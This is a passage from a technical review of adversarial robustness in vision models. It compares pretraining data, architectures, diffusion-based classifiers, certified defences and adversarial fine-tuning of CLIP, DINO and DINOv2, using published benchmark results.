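Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that pretraining on larger datasets improves robustness, but their results support this only for the ResNets. The ResNets' average rose from 6.2% to 13.0% and then 14.7% as the datasets grew, while the ViTs' average went from 15.1% to 16.8% and then 13.1%. ViT-B/16's accuracy under attack fell by more than 60% between the smallest and largest datasets, even though its clean accuracy rose from 77.8% to 85.6%.

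The attack was also weak. It took eight steps from the original image, each moving a pixel value by an eighth of the budget, so a value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. More steps would probably have lowered every score, though not necessarily by the same amount. Each score comes from 1,000 images, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

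### Web photographs and AutoAttack

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran a stronger test in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They used 40-step PGD and AutoAttack on public checkpoints, including two convolutional networks pretrained on web photographs. Their smallest budget was ε = 0.001 (about 0.26/255), and their largest for AutoAttack was ε = 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

| Network | Extra pretraining data | Clean | PGD, 0.26/255 | AutoAttack, 0.26/255 | AutoAttack, 0.77/255 | AutoAttack, 2.6/255 |
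|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 70.0% | 24.9% | 14.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 32x4d | None | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNeXt 32x4d | YFCC100M, 100 million | 80.3% | 23.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Instagram, 940 million | 81.2% | 24.7% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
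| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 79.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% | 8.5% | 0.0% |

The networks pretrained on web photographs were no more robust than the ordinary ResNets, and they were less robust under AutoAttack. The two "32x4d" networks are the closest comparison because they have the same number of parameters and, judging by their names, probably the same architecture. Under AutoAttack at the smallest budget, the one pretrained on Flickr photographs was half as accurate as the other.

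The ViTs were far ahead at 0.26/255, but all three scored below 9% by 0.77/255. At 2.6/255, AutoAttack reduced every network in the table to 0.0%. PGD left the two web-trained networks at 0.4% to 0.5% and the best of the three ViTs at 1.8%. In a separate PGD test at ε = 0.1, about 25.5/255, the ViTs and the Instagram network all scored 0.0%.

### Data, architecture and training recipe

The ViTs' lead at tiny budgets could come from their architecture, their ImageNet-21k training data or their developers' training methods. Other experiments help separate these causes.

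*RobustART* (Tang, Gong et al., 2021) isolated the effect of data by comparing networks with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining, keeping other settings fixed. The extra data improved performance on ordinary corruptions, raising ViT-B/16's score from 29.9 to 50.2. But for both convolutional networks and ViTs, it lowered worst-case robustness, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in a set. The ImageNet-21k networks in *Battle of the Backbones* were also slightly less robust than their ImageNet counterparts.

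A later benchmark of 55 models, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), found mixed effects under AutoAttack. ImageNet-21k pretraining helped ViT and ConvNeXt but hurt Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. The ViT result may partly reflect a poor baseline. ViT-B's clean accuracy was only 75.8% without the extra data, compared with 84.6% with it, so the baseline made fewer correct predictions even before the attack. Even in Zimmerli and colleagues' black-box test, the amount of data mattered much less than model size.

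Architecture has a smaller effect than the ViTs' lead suggests. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei et al., 2021) compares a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT of similar size, after training both for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone. Their clean accuracies were almost identical. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, DeiT-S was 22.1% accurate and the ResNet 17.8%, a gap of about 4 points, compared with 35 between ViT-S/16 and the 32x4d ResNet above. At ε = 4/255, both scored 0.0%. Even the 4-point gap may not be due to architecture, because DeiT-S was trained with stronger augmentation and a different optimiser.

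Tang and colleagues trained all their architectures with the same standard augmentation and still found ViTs more robust than convolutional networks of similar size. But this advantage also disappeared at larger budgets. Their ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% on the worst-case measure at the smallest budgets, which included 0.5/255, and 0.06% at the middle budgets, which included 2/255.

Shao and colleagues attribute the ViTs' advantage to their weaker reliance on fine detail. When they kept only the high frequencies of PGD perturbations at 2.6/255, ViT-S/16 had 40.4% accuracy and the Instagram ResNet-50 had 2.2%. When they kept only the low frequencies, the ResNet did better, with 71.6% against the ViT's 59.8%. These scores overstate the networks' robustness to each frequency band, because the attack filtered the perturbations after computing them, and optimising them within one band would do more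 damage.

The training recipe can matter more than either data or architecture. Shao and colleagues tested four networks with essentially the same ViT-B/16 design.

| Version | Training data | Main difference in training | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.26/255 | AutoAttack, 1.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | ImageNet | Strong augmentation | 81.3% | 20.4% | 0.1% |
| Distilled DeiT | ImageNet | Also learns from a convolutional teacher | 81.8% | 42.7% | 0.2% |
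| ViT | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | Large-scale pretraining | 75.7% | 39.8% | 0.6% |
| ViT-SAM | ImageNet | Sharpness-aware minimisation | 76.7% | 59.8% | 8.4% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small worst-case change to the weights themselves:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + v) over all v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ

where v is the change to the weights and ρ limits its size. This resembles adversarial training, but the change applies to the weights instead of the image. ViT-SAM was the most robust of the four, although it had about a tenth as much training data as the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k. At 2.6/255, however, its accuracy was only 0.1%.

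Tang and colleagues found that label smoothing, a regularisation method that trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label, usually improved robustness. It raised the accuracy of MLP-Mixer, a network with neither attention nor ordinary convolutions, from 0.2% to 8.3% under PGD at 2/255, though gradient masking could account for some of that gain. The augmentation methods Mixup and AugMix, however, lowered worst-case robustness in most cases.

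Augmentation helps more when it resembles the attack. Bai and colleagues attacked networks with four textured patches covering up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Training the same ResNet architecture on the same images with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image over another, raised its accuracy to 49.1% and removed the transformer's apparent advantage.

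### Newer supervised networks

More modern architectures have higher clean accuracy but are no harder to attack. Shao and colleagues tested a small ConvNeXt with 82.7% clean accuracy. At a perturbation size of 0.26/255, its accuracy fell to 42.4% under PGD and 15.9% under AutoAttack. At 0.77/255, AutoAttack reduced it to 0.0%. The largest Swin (197 million parameters, 84.2% clean accuracy) kept 4.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.26/255, while ResNet-18 (12 million parameters) kept 14.3%.

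*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* found that the most robust network without adversarial training was a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but that size had little consistent effect among such networks. A large ConvNeXt with adversarial training had 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses a network with that score as an example of a highly robust classifier.

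There is little recent evidence on undefended networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 36 architectures, each with and without adversarial training, using 20-step PGD on 50,000 images. The architectures were ViTs and older convolutional families such as ResNet and EfficientNet. A limited search found no white-box test from 2025 or 2026 of ConvNeXt V2 or Swin V2 without adversarial training.

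## Are classifiers built from diffusion models an exception?

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, provide the strongest evidence for robustness without adversarial training. A classifier built from one kept 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255, which reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to nearly zero. A related classifier is provably robust to smaller perturbations, so some of this robustness is real. But no outside group appears to have re-tested the 75.67% result, and diffusion models are much less robust when used as frozen encoders, as CLIP and DINOv2 are.

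### How a diffusion model classifies an image

In training, a diffusion model receives an image x mixed with Gaussian noise η and has to predict the noise:

xₜ = aₜx + σₜη

The numbers aₜ and σₜ set the amounts of image and noise at noise level t. Predicting the noise is equivalent to reconstructing the image, because subtracting the noise from the noisy image leaves the original. Many diffusion models also take a class label y, so a user can ask for a picture of a dog.

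The same network can classify an image in three steps:

1. Add noise to the image at many different levels.
2. For each class in turn, give the network that class as the label and let it predict the noise.
3. Average the squared errors for each class and choose the class with the lowest average.

As formulas, with η̂ for the network's prediction and wₜ for the weight of each noise level:

E(y) = average over t and η of wₜ ‖η̂(xₜ, t, y) − η‖²

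p(y | x) = exp(−E(y)) / Σₖ exp(−E(k))

The second line is Bayes' theorem for equally common classes. Up to a constant, −E(y) is a lower bound on log p(x | y), the model's log-likelihood for the image given class y.

Suppose the choice is between "cat" and "dog", and the errors at three noise levels are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Noise level | Error with the label "cat" | Error with the label "dog" |
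|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| High | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%. An attacker has to close the gap of 1.5, for instance by raising the average error for "cat" to 3.8 and lowering the one for "dog" to 3.7. The same small change to the pixels must do this across many noise levels and random draws of noise, and at the higher levels the noise is much larger than the change.

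Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) also offer a theoretical argument in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. They derive the best possible diffusion model for a set of images and find that a classifier built from it has 100% robust accuracy. This result is less impressive because the set includes the test images. The model has in effect memorised each one with its label, and an attacked image is still closest to its original.

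### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

A real diffusion model does much worse. Chen and colleagues' plain diffusion classifier fell from 93.55% accuracy to 35.94% under attack at 8/255. Their Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) therefore changes the image before classifying it. It adjusts the pixels five times to lower the diffusion model's error, computed without a class label, and keeps every value within 8/255 of the input. This is meant to move an attacked image back to a region where the model's estimates are accurate.

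They tested 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack. Backpropagating through the adjustment step takes a lot of memory, so the attack used BPDA and computed the gradient as if the step changed nothing. The times below are for classifying one image on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Classifier | Clean | Attacked, 8/255 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 9.76 |
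| Adjustment step, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 0.10 |
| RDC, all classes in one pass | 89.85% | 75.67% | 1.43 |
| RDC, one class at a time | 88.18% | 80.07% | 9.86 |
| Best adversarially trained network | 93.36% | 70.90% | 0.01 |
| SBGC, an earlier generative classifier | 95.04% | 0.00% | 15.78 |

The faster RDC uses a modified network that predicts the noise for all ten classes at once. It beat the best adversarially trained network by 4.77 points, but took over 100 times as long per image. Each score is based on 512 images and has a margin of error of about four points, so the lead is uncertain.

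Most of the gain over the plain classifier comes from the adjustment step, since an ordinary classifier reached 71.68% with that step. The plain classifier's 35.94% is therefore a better measure of what the diffusion model's training achieves by itself. It is still well above the 10% expected from guessing, and AutoAttack can test the plain classifier directly, without BPDA.

Generative classifiers aren't automatically robust. SBGC also uses a model closely related to diffusion models to compute the probability of an image under each class, though by a different method, and it failed on every attacked image. Two other generative classifiers, HybViT and JEM, scored 0.00% and 8.20%.

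The tests on harder datasets were smaller. On 128 CIFAR-100 images at 8/255, RDC scored 53.12% and the best adversarially trained network scored 42.67%. On 256 images from Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad groups, RDC scored 58.40% at 4/255 and the best adversarially trained network scored 56.64%, a difference of four or five images.

No AutoAttack result seems to exist for a diffusion classifier on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Computing time is a likely reason. A classifier that needs 9.76 seconds for ten classes would need about 16 minutes for 1,000, even with the same small images and network, and an attack has to run the classifier many times.

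### Was the attack strong enough?

RDC combines random noise and a long computation, two features that often hide gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against some diffusion defences to these features, which make gradients vanish or explode, vary from run to run, and require too much memory to compute.

Chen and colleagues tested for these problems. The gradients of their diffusion classifier barely changed between runs, with an average cosine similarity of about 98%. Averaging the gradient over five or ten runs didn't help the attacker, although they tried this on only 64 images. They also computed the exact gradient for a version of RDC with one adjustment instead of five. Accuracy was 69.53% under the exact gradient, compared with 69.92% under BPDA.

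The exact-gradient test is the most important of these, but it doesn't cover the classifier that scored 75.67%, because Chen and colleagues couldn't fit the exact gradient for five adjustments in memory. BPDA ignores the adjustment step when computing the gradient, and the resulting error could grow with each adjustment.

Some of their other results suggest that attacks failed to find adversarial images. StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values, lowered the accuracy of the best adversarially trained network to 2.93% but left the plain diffusion classifier at its clean accuracy. Another attack left RDC at 90.04%, slightly above its clean accuracy. A worst-case attack can't raise accuracy, so this one was evidently ineffective.

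The adjustment step raises a more specific doubt because the standard version picks one random noise level for each adjustment. When Chen and colleagues made the step less random by averaging over all noise levels, the accuracy of an ordinary classifier placed after it fell from 71.68% to 2.34%. They argue that the randomness makes the classifier itself smoother and doesn't just confuse the attacker. The same change lowered the slower RDC's accuracy only from 80.07% to 73.24%, so the diffusion classifier depends on this randomness much less than an ordinary classifier does.

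The strongest reply to the masking objection is an experiment in which Chen and colleagues trained their modified diffusion network with cross-entropy on labels instead of noise prediction. It classified 82.48% of clean test images correctly but had 0% robust accuracy, so the attack could break a classifier with this architecture and kind of randomness. The result also suggests that the diffusion classifier's robustness comes from the denoising objective rather than the network's design.

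### What happened to a related defence

Researchers have re-tested diffusion purification more thoroughly than diffusion classifiers. DiffPure, the best-known purification method, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its original evaluation gave 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Chen and colleagues reduced that to 44.53% with an attack that used exact gradients, 200 steps of PGD and averaging over random noise.

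Other estimates differ widely. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one of 45.83%, close to Chen and colleagues' figure, and another of 16.8% from a test that controlled the randomness. Researchers disagree about whether such a test is fair. An attacker who knows the random noise in advance has an advantage that a real attacker might lack if the defender draws new noise for every image.

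An attack called DiffBreak does more damage. It makes smooth, low-frequency changes that a denoiser tends to leave in place. In *TARO* (2026), it reduced the robust accuracy of both DiffPure and a one-step denoiser to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks rather than how far each pixel value moves, so this result isn't comparable with scores at 8/255.

The fall in DiffPure's scores doesn't refute RDC. DiffPure's final decision comes from an ordinary classifier, which slight traces of the attack can mislead. When Chen and colleagues replaced that classifier with their diffusion classifier, accuracy rose from 53.52% to 69.92%. But they describe RDC's adjustment step as a form of purification, and first estimates for purification have been too high by 25 points or more.

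A limited search found no independent re-evaluation of RDC from 2025 or 2026. A later comparison lists it at 73.24%, but that figure matches one in Chen and colleagues' results, so it may not be a new measurement. A convincing test would compute exact gradients through all five adjustments, average them over many noise draws and use several thousand images.

### What the certificate guarantees

A certificate proves that no change within a given limit can alter the prediction, so the result doesn't depend on the strength of any particular attack. Chen's group developed one in a follow-up paper, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024).

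They first proved that a plain diffusion classifier's probabilities can change only gradually as the image changes, because the classifier averages over random noise. The resulting guarantee is weak. It can never cover a change with a Euclidean length above 0.39, and the average length it covered in practice was 0.156. For a CIFAR image, that average is about 0.7/255 per pixel value if the attacker changes all values equally.

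To get a stronger guarantee, they used randomised smoothing, a general method that works with any classifier:

1. Make thousands of copies of the image and add different Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Classify every copy and take the most common answer.
3. From the votes, compute a safe lower estimate p_A of the winner's true share and a safe upper estimate p_B of the runner-up's.

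The answer then can't change for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The proof works because a small shift of the image hardly changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. It doesn't use the network's gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result.

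Smoothing needs a classifier that works on very noisy images. Most networks classify such images poorly, but a diffusion model is trained on images at every noise level. Chen and colleagues adapted the formula for E(y) to start from a noisy image, and certified 512 images from each of two datasets. Every certificate of radius R also covers a small pixel budget, because changing each of an image's n values by at most R/√n produces a total change of length at most R.

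| Limit on Euclidean length | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Equivalent pixel budget | ImageNet accuracy, 64 × 64 pixels | Equivalent pixel budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 1.2/255 | 46.3% | 0.6/255 |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 2.3/255 | 38.3% | 1.2/255 |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 3.5/255 | 35.2% | 1.7/255 |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 4.6/255 | 32.8% | 2.3/255 |

The result in the last row is unusually strong for a model without adversarial training. At least 32.8% of the ImageNet pictures would keep their correct label under any attack at 2.3/255, while ordinary CLIP models fell to 0.0% at 2/255. However, the CLIP images had at least 224 × 224 pixels, and at 224 × 224 a length of 1.0 corresponds to only about 0.7/255.

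The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the diffusion classifier, and it holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty because it relies on a sample of votes. When each pixel value can change by up to 8/255, the total change to a CIFAR image can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, so these certificates don't confirm RDC's 75.67%.

These classifiers need far too much computation for most uses. The CIFAR-10 evaluation used 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, or 100 million network evaluations per image, although the paper reports a billion. The ImageNet evaluation used 1,000 copies and quickly discarded unlikely classes.

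### Is training on noise already a defence?

Diffusion pretraining exposes the network to Gaussian noise, which is also how researchers usually prepare a classifier for randomised smoothing. Diffusion models are a less surprising exception because their standard objective already includes part of this defence. However, the noise is random, whereas adversarial training uses perturbations chosen to fool the model.

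Noise alone doesn't explain the results, though. In the certified comparison, the original smoothing method, which trains a classifier on noisy images, reached 61.0% on CIFAR-10 at a length of 0.25, compared with 82.2% for the diffusion classifier. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, found a similar difference when they used a frozen network's features to guide another network's adversarial training. Features from a denoising network raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%, while those from a network with the same encoder design, trained to classify noisy images, lowered it to 62.62%.

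Placing a diffusion model in front of other encoders can also make them more robust. An earlier method removes the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and certified 73.8% on CIFAR-10 at a length of 0.25. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tested denoising as a defence for DINOv2. Adding and removing a lot of noise worked against every attack in the test, while a smaller amount gave uneven protection. In such systems the robustness comes from the added denoiser, not the encoder's pretraining.

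### Stable Diffusion and a smaller diffusion classifier

Two other papers report high scores for diffusion classifiers, but the attacks they used make those scores less certain. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) built a classifier from Stable Diffusion 2.0, a text-to-image model, by using class names as prompts. It tested the classifier on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with an attack budget of 0.05, or about 12.8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 79.52% without further training and 82.81% after training on attacked images.

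These scores measure transfer, because the researchers made the adversarial images on a ResNet-50 and never used Stable Diffusion's gradients. Even so, PGD images made on the same ResNet lowered the untrained classifier's score to 42.30%, so the AutoAttack images were far from the worst case. The 82.81% score isn't evidence of robustness without adversarial training, because that model had learned from attacked images.

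*Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (Mei, Dong and Xu, 2024) presents a classifier that needs little enough computation to be evaluated on complete test sets. On CIFAR-10, the network has 9.39 million parameters and needs only four denoising steps. It learns from labelled images to turn each image into a fixed pattern for its class, and it predicts the class whose pattern is nearest to its output. One classification takes about 27 billion operations, compared with about 14 trillion for DiffPure.

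| Dataset | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | 20-step PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4% | 42.0% | 33.4% | 17.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 37.65% | 22.84% | 16.03% | 13.48% |

The CIFAR-10 scores show two warning signs of gradient masking. Single-step FGSM did slightly more damage than PGD, and accuracy under PGD stayed almost level as the budget grew to 20/255. The 59.9% accuracy under AutoAttack is more credible, but an attack designed for this classifier might lower it. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the adversarially trained networks in the comparison did better than this classifier under AutoAttack.

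### Diffusion features as an ordinary encoder

All the classifiers above need many steps or a special procedure to make a prediction. For a fairer comparison with CLIP or DINOv2, one can freeze the diffusion model, take features from one of its middle layers and train a small classifier on them. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) does this with diffusion models trained without class labels. It adds a fixed amount of noise to each image, runs the network once and uses the features from one block.

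The table shows CIFAR-10 scores for features from the same block. A later timestep means more added noise.

| Classifier | Clean | 10-step PGD | 20-step PGD | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, timestep 10 | 81.00% | 81.27% | 60.64% | 59.55% | 4.00% |
| Linear, timestep 30 | 77.00% | 77.35% | 49.19% | 40.93% | 5.00% |
| Attention layer, timestep 50 | 81.00% | 80.96% | 34.05% | 33.40% | 46.00% |
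| Attention layer, timestep 90 | 73.00% | 73.79% | 39.43% | 44.38% | 56.00% |
| Fine-tuned supervised ViT-B/16 | 97.88% | 52.04% | 0.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With a linear probe, the usual test for a frozen encoder, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 5% or less. The attention classifiers seem far more robust, but their AutoAttack scores overstate their worst-case accuracy. At timestep 90, the attention classifier scored 56% under AutoAttack but 44.38% under APGD alone, even though AutoAttack includes APGD. A likely cause is that the classifier draws new random noise on every run, so an image that fools it once may not fool it again.

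Huang, Chen and Lin re-tested the attention classifier at timestep 50. When they averaged the attacker's gradient over many random draws of noise, the classifier's accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. Random guessing would give 10%.

Yagoda and colleagues also report that, under 10-step PGD on ImageNet, a linear classifier scores 46.3% and one with an attention layer scores 39.0%. These scores would be exceptional for frozen features, but they are weak evidence of robustness. In the CIFAR-10 test, the same type of attack had almost no effect on the diffusion features and left the supervised ViT at 52.04%, while 20 steps reduced the ViT to 0.27%. The paper also doesn't state the perturbation budget for the ImageNet scores.

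Some robustness remains without randomness. Huang, Chen and Lin trained a linear probe on CIFAR-10 diffusion features and kept the added noise fixed, so that the attacker faced a deterministic network. The probe was more robust than a standard supervised network at small budgets but far less robust than an adversarially trained one at larger budgets.

Their frequency measurements are also relevant to MAE's weakness. Diffusion features were less sensitive to high frequencies than a standard network's features, even though diffusion models, like MAE, learn by predicting pixel values. Pixel targets therefore don't always make an encoder depend on fine detail. A diffusion model has to recover the image from a version in which noise hides much of that detail, while MAE receives its visible patches without noise.

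## What does adversarial training add?

Ordinary CLIP models lose all their ImageNet accuracy under attacks of size 4/255. Adversarially training them for two epochs on ImageNet raises it to between 16% and 43%, depending on the model and recipe, and a CLIP-style model trained adversarially throughout pretraining reaches 60%. Apart from classifiers built on diffusion models, no model without adversarial training comes close to these results under a strong attack. Adversarial training requires more computation and, on most tasks, lowers clean accuracy. It also protects less well against perturbations of a different kind or size from those used in training.

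### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise Mądry and colleagues' average worst-case loss:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Each training step approximates the inner maximum by running a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then moves toward the outer minimum by updating the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The perturbations go out of date as soon as the weights change, so the next batch needs new ones.

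Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) puts the compute for training with ten-step attacks at about ten times that of ordinary training.

Training with fewer attack steps is faster but can leave the model vulnerable to stronger attacks. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a small ViT with one-step attacks, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 19.3% because it had learned to resist only the one-step attack. Fine-tuning with two-step attacks raised accuracy to 36.9%.

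### TeCoA and FARE

Two recipes add robustness to an encoder that someone has already trained. TeCoA applies the min-max objective to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. With f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder and t_c for the prompt naming class c, its loss for an image of class y is

L = max over δ of −log( exp(cos(f(x + δ), g(t_y))) / Σ_c exp(cos(f(x + δ), g(t_c))) )

The training uses ImageNet's classes and changes only the image encoder. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with this. The loss includes only prompts for ImageNet classes, so training can distort the embeddings of other images. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on an embedding's length, so the length can drift. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it can affect LLaVA, whose language model receives features of unnormalised length.

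Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original encoder and trains the new one with

L = max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

The attacker runs an embedding attack, and training pulls the embedding back. Because δ = 0 is among the allowed changes, a low loss also means that clean images keep nearly the same embeddings as before. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the similarity to any text prompt then changes little too:

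|cos(f(x), g(t)) − cos(f₀(x), g(t))| ≤ 2 ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / max(‖f(x)‖, ‖f₀(x)‖)

A developer can therefore swap the new encoder into a finished system without retraining the rest. FARE also works for encoders such as DINO and DINOv2 that have no text encoder.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran both recipes for two epochs on ImageNet with ten-step attacks. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP originally, so the extra passes the attacks require matter little when fine-tuning is this short.

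### CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 under one protocol

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied FARE to all three kinds of encoder with a training budget of 4/255. They tested the encoders on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people judged which of two pictures looks more like a reference picture. The encoder chooses the picture whose embedding is closer to the reference's. With two choices, guessing gives 50%. The attacker changes the reference picture by up to 4/255, using 100 steps of APGD.

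| Encoder | Original, clean | Original, attacked | After FARE, clean | After FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 71.5% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 1.1% | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 85.7% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 70.3% |

Before FARE, the attacker could make all three encoders choose the wrong picture almost every time. After FARE, their scores under attack were within two points of each other. The adversarial training method mattered more than the pretraining objective, since the same CLIP model reached 79.4% with TeCoA.

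These scores are better supported than most. For a convolutional CLIP model with FARE, accuracy under attack was 74.3% after both 50 and 1,000 steps, and the gradient-free Square Attack found no further adversarial images.

Clean accuracy rose for all three encoders, which is unusual for adversarial training. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features with little meaning for people, so the remaining ones match human judgement better. But each NIGHTS trial is only one choice between two pictures. On BAPPS, which uses small distorted patches of photographs, the same three FARE encoders scored between 18% and 24% under attack, well below chance.

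### The cost in clean accuracy

In classification, adversarial training shows the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images. Croce and colleagues tested the CLIP models on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. These are the results for ViT-B/16.

| Version | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 4/255 |
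|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 70.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 61.2% | 38.9% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| TeCoA | 64.0% | 47.9% | 31.9% | 51.5% | 26.4% |

TeCoA, which trains on ImageNet labels, does better on ImageNet but loses 20 points of clean accuracy on the other datasets, compared with 15 for FARE. Both meet the standard for meaningful robustness, but attacks at 4/255 can still reduce ImageNet accuracy from its clean level by two thirds for FARE and by half for TeCoA.

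Adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget reduces clean performance less but also gives less robustness. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Schlarmann and colleagues found that a FARE encoder trained at 2/255 had a clean caption score of 109.9, compared with 102.4 for one trained at 4/255 and 115.5 for ordinary CLIP. Under attack at 4/255, the encoder trained at 2/255 scored 31.0 and the one trained at 4/255 scored 40.9.

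### Robust encoders inside larger systems

Hossain and Imteaj, in *SLADE*, tested a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA on COCO captions. Attacks at 4/255 reduced its score from 125.9 to 17.5 with an ordinary CLIP encoder, but only from 124.4 to 90.5 with a FARE encoder. The language model was not retrained for the FARE encoder.

The score of 90.5 probably overestimates worst-case performance. Mei and colleagues' attack, which used only the encoder, reduced a LLaVA of that size to 6.5 at the same budget, so the attack that left ordinary CLIP with 17.5 was not the strongest available. Tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA also give lower scores for FARE.

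| Test at 4/255 | LLaVA size | Ordinary CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Imteaj | 13 billion | 17.5 | 90.5 |
| Malik and colleagues, single APGD run | 7 billion | 12.9 | 67.2 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, sequence of attacks | 7 billion | 3.1 | 40.9 |

FARE's advantage survives in every row, but its size depends heavily on the attack.

Adversarially trained encoders can also be used in content filters. LAION, which publishes large image–text datasets, removed about 176 million images with a detector for unsafe pictures built on CLIP. Croce and colleagues attacked this detector at 8/255, using the CLIP encoder's weights but not the small classifier on top. The share of unsafe pictures it caught fell from 99.6% to 28.2%. For a detector that uses a FARE encoder to compare pictures with labelled examples, the share fell from 98.4% to 82.8%. An attacker with the whole LAION detector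 could reduce its detection rate to zero, but Croce and colleagues report no equally complete attack on the FARE detector.

### Attacks from the start of pretraining

Two epochs on ImageNet are very little beside CLIP's original training. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, argue that such short fine-tuning overfits and damages what the model had learned. Their ΔCLIP puts the attacker into the contrastive loss itself:

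minimise over θ: max L_con(x + δ, w) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is a batch of images, w the matching texts and L_con the CLIP loss. The attacker changes the images so that they match the wrong texts, and the encoder learns to match them correctly anyway. The text encoder trains first, on clean data, and then stays frozen.

Wang and colleagues say that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more computation, which is a serious obstacle on a dataset of about a billion pairs. They reduce the computation by starting with 112 × 112 pixel images and two-step attacks, then moving to 224 pixels with three steps and 336 with four. They also add a captioning loss, because early experiments suggested it helped both clean accuracy and robustness.

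| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | ObjectNet, clean | ObjectNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 76.6% | 0.0% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 9.7% |
| TeCoA ViT-L/14 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| ΔCLIP ViT-H/14, 336 pixels | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

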